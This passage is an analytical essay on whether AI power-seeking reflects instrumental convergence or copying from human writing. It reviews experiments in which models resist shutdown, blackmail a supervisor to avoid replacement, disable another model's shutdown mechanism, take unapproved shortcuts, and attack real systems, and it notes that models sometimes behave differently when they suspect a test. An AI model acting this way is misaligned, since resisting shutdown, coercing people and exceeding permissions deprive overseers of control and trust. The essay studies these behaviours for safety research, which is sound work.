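Most deployed agents learned in narrower settings than the ones they work in. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and when researchers put it in new environments, it caused deforestation. One interpretation is that the agent carried over its habit of chopping fast, which left trees to harvest later where they were plentiful but removed that option where they were scarce.

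Another agent was trained to open chests with keys, and learned to pursue the keys as well as the chests. In places with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The extra keys were useless to it without opening chests, though collecting them looks a little like gathering resources. Someone who saw only the pile of keys could easily mistake a habit left over from training for a response to option structure.

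These examples show two ways projection can go wrong. An agent may fail to protect options that matter in the new setting because they didn't matter in the old one, or it may gather things that are no longer useful. In both cases, we would predict its behaviour better by studying its training than by studying people who face the same choice now.

A planning agent can adjust to new options without further training because it can work out what they lead to. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals, showing that they must contain a model of their environment even if they can't always see what state they are in. In one example, the agent tries to move right and sometimes can't tell whether it has moved. If deployed agents are general in this sense, their models will include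 some of the effects of their actions, but the result doesn't show that the models include every option, such as a switch in another building.

One new option can be enough to make an agent that plans resist shutdown, even if it never saw a shutdown button in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 100 and stopping at 60. If there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button, leaving it alone is worth 96. If interfering reduces the chance to 1%, interfering is worth 99.6. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent will reliably interfere if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed.

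One of those conditions is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button, and training can change that. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something he has found than leave it, but he drops it when Thorstad asks. An agent could similarly prefer to finish its work but to stop if somebody objects. Designers who want this can include requests to stop in the training tasks and reward the agent for complying.

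It is uncertain whether the lesson carries over to a wider setting. Thorstad argues that training on a broader range of situations makes goals less likely to go wrong, much as it does in people, and that a language model is far less likely than a simple game-playing agent to confuse keys with chests. This is plausible for mistakes about what a task requires, because the model has been trained on many descriptions of similar tasks. It is less reassuring about options that designers consider too risky to offer in training, because the agent will have had no practice at turning them down.

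### When someone designs the options

Developers arrange the options of AI systems to influence what the systems do, whereas nobody did this for wild animals. One could argue that this makes evidence from organisms irrelevant, since whether an AI system has a reason to seek power will depend on decisions its developers haven't made yet.

Parents who lock the medicine cupboard are in a similar position. They know that other toddlers have opened unlocked cupboards. This is good evidence of what their own child would do if the lock broke, though it doesn't show that the child will get at the medicine. The evidence is still relevant with the lock in place, because it is the reason for having one.

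The same holds for premise (5). People's habit of keeping their options open predicts very little about an agent whose developer gives it no lasting options. It becomes more relevant if the developer later gives the agent credentials and an ongoing job. We can't infer how common power-seeking will be among deployed agents from how common it is among people, because developers may have removed most of the choices that would encourage it.

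Saklakov's model shows how much a designer might change an agent's incentive to seize control. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, and assuming the agent loses nothing through conflict, seizing control gains it about 49 steps' reward if the chance of shutdown is 1% per step. The gain falls to about 8 steps' reward if the chance is one in 1,000, and disappears if it is one in 10,000. So people could remove the incentive by hardly ever using the off switch, but they would then lose much of the benefit of having one. Restarting the agent quickly after each shutdown would reduce its loss and keep the switch useful, at least if the agent's work could wait.

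Designers can also add options, as with Thorstad's Dreamland. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that power-seeking seems to lead to control of the Earth if we assume the Earth is the main place an AI system can act. Giving a system somewhere else to act might reduce conflict with humans, but only if the new place had what the system wanted and the system didn't also want what was on Earth.

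Designers also choose the system's goal, or at least try to. Turner and colleagues cite research on a game with a human player and an AI agent. An agent that minimised the human's control over the game behaved as an adversary, while agents that tried to increase people's control were helpful. So whether a system takes options away from others depends on the goal its designers give it as well as on what the setting allows.

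This control is incomplete. A misconfiguration can open a way out of a closed environment, and a customer may give an agent more passwords than its developer expected. An agent that can write and run programs can also make new tools. Agents can therefore gain options that nobody designed, and the longer an agent works in an open setting, the less we may be able to infer from its designed options about what it can do.

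Suppose a company tells an employee that she will lose access to its files on Friday. If she still has work to finish, she may copy what she needs before then. An AI agent with the same unfinished work, the same deadline and permission to copy files faces a similar choice, so her behaviour is some evidence about what it will do. Her behaviour is hardly any evidence about what the same model will do when it answers a single question in training, because nothing it could save then would be useful to it later.

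## Whether AI systems' behaviour fits convergence or copying from humans

An AI agent that copies files before it loses access to them is behaving like the employee with unfinished work. It may have worked out that it will need the files, in which case option structure explains the behaviour. Or it may have copied the habit from human writing, since language models learn from an enormous amount of it, including many accounts of people preparing to lose something. A more ordinary explanation is that its user told it both to finish the job and to give up the files on Friday, and it guessed wrongly which instruction mattered more.

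### What each explanation lets us project

Convergence and copying both let us draw conclusions about AI systems from people, but the conclusions differ. If convergence is right, we can expect AI systems to share people's sensitivity to what is useful. For example, an agent would save the files it will need and leave the rest. This prediction applies even to a system trained on no human writing, but it fails if the system's goals or options are too different from ours.

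If AI systems copy their behaviour from humans, we can also expect them to have human habits that are useless to them, such as a taste for choosing or a dislike of being told what to do. But models learn from what people write, which differs from what people do. Novels, for example, describe prisoners escaping far more often than prisoners serving out their sentences. Much of the text about AI in a model's training data is fiction or safety research, so the model may behave as people imagine an AI would. Later training may also remove some of what it learned.

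Copying also makes the AI system's behaviour weaker evidence for premise (3), just as common descent with humans makes monkeys' behaviour weaker evidence than that of species that came to seek power independently.

Power-seeking that helps a model reach its goal fits both convergence and copying from humans, but copying is the better explanation when the power-seeking does nothing for the goal. Similarly, two students may reach the right answer independently, but the same odd error in both scripts suggests that one copied the other.

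### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it told them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

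A request to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction brought it down to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports a rise from 93% to 97% for Grok 4 under stricter instructions. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, so the two results may come from different versions of the test. Palisade concluded that unclear instructions could not fully explain the behaviour.

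Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Over 1,000 runs of each version, the model complied 7% of the time with the original instructions and 84% of the time when they warned it that a shutdown might come. It complied every time when they made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, even when they said that its machine would be wiped and a newer model would replace it. The same clear instructions worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

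The researchers also repeated the test with the unclear instructions but moved the shutdown to after the maths was finished. All three models complied every time. A model that had copied a fear of death from people would have had as much reason to resist then as before, so this result favours the explanation that the models were trying to finish their task and the instructions didn't make clear which one took priority.

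One commenter replied that trying to finish a task is what convergence predicts. Omohundro's chess robot has no reason to resist shutdown once there is no more chess to play. The commenter added that an AI system doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because each new task could give it a reason to avoid interruption. This seems logically right. But an experiment with one sort of task provides at most one instance of the behaviour, so it can't show that many different tasks lead to it. The models also stopped resisting as soon as someone clearly asked them to.

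### A threat of replacement

In the best-known version of Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiment (Aengus Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

The experimenters tested 16 models and varied the models' reasons for acting badly. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even though their goals didn't conflict with the company's. The need to finish a task explains this less well, at least if the replacement would have done the same job. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that some models reasoned about the organisation's interests rather than their own. A harmful act was also the only way for the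 model to preserve its goal, so the model may have treated the scenario as a puzzle with one solution.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains such results by the model's goal, its environment and the available actions, as convergence would. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran a related test about sabotaging research and found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the story called the AI something other than Claude. If only the goal, environment and available actions mattered, the name should have made no difference.

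Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text in pretraining. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which it had no tools. Given a dramatic story and tools, it probably acted like an AI in science fiction. In a public statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

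To test this, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although they had not written the stories with blackmail in mind. Training on thousands of examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar situations reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the refusal reduced it to about 3%.

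This is fairly good evidence that the text a model is trained on affects its behaviour, but a remedy can work without undoing the original cause. Lessons in honesty may stop a cashier from stealing even if she wanted the money for ordinary reasons. The effect of the name is also ambiguous. It shows that the safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude, but the model's behaviour without that character could come from a copied plot or from its own reasoning about how to avoid replacement.

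### Changing what a model reads

A more direct test is to change the training text from the start. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same sort of text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

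The researchers then described situations to each model and offered it two actions in each. They designed the bad action to be useful for many goals, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | First set | Second set |
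|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The differences favour copying, because all four models faced the same choices and only their training text differed. Some of the effect lasted after all the models had gone through the same further training. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples then chose badly 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

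However, a model that guessed at random would pick the bad action half the time, so 45% is little evidence of a strong tendency to seek power. The models also only chose between written answers, with no lasting options to protect and no need to plan, so convergence had little chance to appear. The filter removed text about AI but left in text about ambitious people, so the models could have copied the remaining bad choices too.

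The text about AI that Tice and colleagues discuss includes technical AI safety research as well as fiction. If a model resists shutdown partly because it was trained on text predicting that AI systems will do so, its behaviour does not independently confirm Bostrom's thesis.

Some models also protect other models. In experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI system it had a good history with. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that the prompts did not stress finishing any task. A Google DeepMind team had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts left out such language. Narrow pursuit of a task fits the DeepMind result but not the protection of another model, unless that model was useful for the task. A second Fortune article (2026) mentions the possibility that models learned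 a wish to protect others, including strangers, from human writing. Protection that doesn't help with a task looks more like copying from humans than convergence, although a reluctance to cause harm could also produce it.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) instead looks for inconsistent decisions, to remove the influence of a particular scenario. Suppose a model recommends replacing any system with a better one, except when the model itself would be replaced. Neither an unfinished task nor a vague instruction would explain the exception. But the model could have copied this partiality from people, who often make exceptions for themselves, so we can't tell from inconsistency alone whether option structure contributes to it.

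### Changing what a shortcut is good for

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, came closest to testing option structure by intervention. They gave ten models seven office jobs on a simulated computer system. In one, the model had to stop a budget shortfall from slowing the company's online services. The official route was to cut back some services and ask for an extension. The shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. In another, the shortcut kept a computer running past its scheduled shutdown.

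Each job had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, which made 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The versions differed as follows:

- When the rules banned the shortcut and the official route was open, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210.
- When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the job, but in only 0.5% if it didn't.
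- Saying that success was critical made no difference. Adding that the model's own existence was at stake lowered the rate by half a percentage point.

Models therefore took the shortcut more often when it was more useful, even though permission stayed the same, as convergence predicts. Making the scenario more dramatic had no effect, which counts against the view that models act out science-fiction plots, at least in dull office work. Confusion explains some cases, since vague rules raised the rate by about five points, but it doesn't explain most of them. In 69 of the 83 cases confirmed by a review of the records, the model had opened the relevant rules before it took the shortcut, and in 74 it had tried the official route first.

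The two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In the blocked version of the budget job, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Both had the same options, so the difference must come from what training had led them to pursue or avoid.

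Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that usefulness for a task doesn't establish convergence across final goals. The seven jobs had different aims, but each had its own shortcut.

### Rewarding success

If AI systems seek power because it is useful, one might expect training that rewards success to strengthen power-seeking. Yufei He and colleagues asked in 2025 whether it does, and built a test called InstrumentalEval. Its 76 scenarios cover acts such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the test to 16 versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in training.

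Another AI model judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning. It found such reasoning in 25% of answers when the model had only been trained to imitate examples. The share rose to 38% after training on preferred answers and 46% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model of the same family, it fell from 36% after imitation training to 22% at the end of reinforcement learning, with no measurements in between.

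So rewarding success does not always increase this kind of reasoning. This is limited evidence against convergence, because the rewards depended on giving correct answers to tasks such as maths and programming problems, and such answers leave the model with no lasting options to protect. The fall in this reasoning also fits copying, since training may have moved the model away from patterns it had learned from text.

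The measurements are also rough. At the 46% peak, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers. In one scenario, the researchers ask how a model would handle climate sceptics at a conference and explicitly invite it to include steps that people might not notice, so a model that includes such steps may only be following the hint. They also capped the length of each answer, which may have cut off part of later versions' answers if those versions reasoned at greater length.

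### Reckless work on real systems

The clearest cases outside the laboratory come from security exercises that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Each model was asked to find a hidden piece of data in a practice network and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

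In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. During the incident, the model looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account. This resembles the chess robot's reason for seeking money, which was to buy books. But the model sought money for only one purchase in one exercise, and it stopped looking when it found a free alternative.

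Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that the systems were real. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to escape oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the exercise, which a system trying to stay active would be unlikely to do. This is a company's account of its own products, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

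Confusion clearly played a part. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but mistakenly treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of the incident with signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, because when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unmistakable.

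Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is evidence that the model was narrowly pursuing its task rather than merely confused.

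All of these incidents involved models that had instructions to break into something. They are evidence that a model may ignore serious harm to finish a job, but not yet that models seek power for many different goals. The case for convergence would be much stronger if models doing translation, bookkeeping and crop planning had all sought money and accounts.

### Models that suspect a test

Nearly all this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly identify them as tests. In the DeepMind shutdown experiment, Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a trick, or that getting round it was the real puzzle. A model may therefore resist shutdown because it interprets resistance as what the testers want, or behave well because it interprets the situation as monitored.

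cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit records, investigators who looked at the model's internal activity linked a suspicion of being tested to a choice that the model made. The figure was 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

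Reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. We also can't rely on a model's claim that it thought a situation was unreal. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing this, and they advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation.

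### An experiment to separate the explanations

Tice and colleagues changed what models read but gave them no lasting options. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed models' options without changing what they read. An experiment that changed both, and also varied the models' goals, could distinguish convergence from copying.

Suppose researchers build a simulated farm where an agent can set aside seed, tools and fuel before winter. Some agents are language models trained on ordinary text. Others are trained on text with as little as possible about AI or the pursuit of power. A third group has learned only by acting in simulated worlds, without any text. Within each group, the researchers use training to give some agents the goal of growing wheat, others of digging ponds, and others of mapping the fields, so that the results don't depend on how an agent interprets an instruction. They add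 instructions separately and vary how clear these are.

| Change | If convergence is right | If copying is right | If confusion is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stores become useless for the goal | Agents stop gathering them | Agents that have read about power may continue | Little change |
| The goal changes but the stores stay useful | Agents still gather them | Depends on how people write about that goal | Little change |
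| The agent has read nothing about power | Still gathers, if it can plan | Gathers less or not at all | Little change |
| Instructions say clearly which rule comes first | Gathers wherever the rules allow it | May gather even when it is useless | Stops breaking the rules |

If the agents were narrowly pursuing a task, they would gather for one goal but not for the others. To reduce the effect of suspicion, the farm should look like the agents' ordinary work and contain no villains or threats.

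What the models read would be the hardest part to control. Power appears in history, novels and chess manuals, and a model that has read none of them may also be worse at planning. If it failed to store fuel for the winter, we wouldn't know whether it lacked a human habit or hadn't foreseen the need. The researchers would first have to check that every agent could plan equally well on tasks that don't involve power.

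The results might well be mixed. Suppose that agents trained without any text stored fuel whenever it would help with their goal, while agents trained on ordinary text did the same but also stored fuel they could never use. Convergence would explain the useful fuel, and the amount of useless fuel would roughly measure how much the second group had copied from people.
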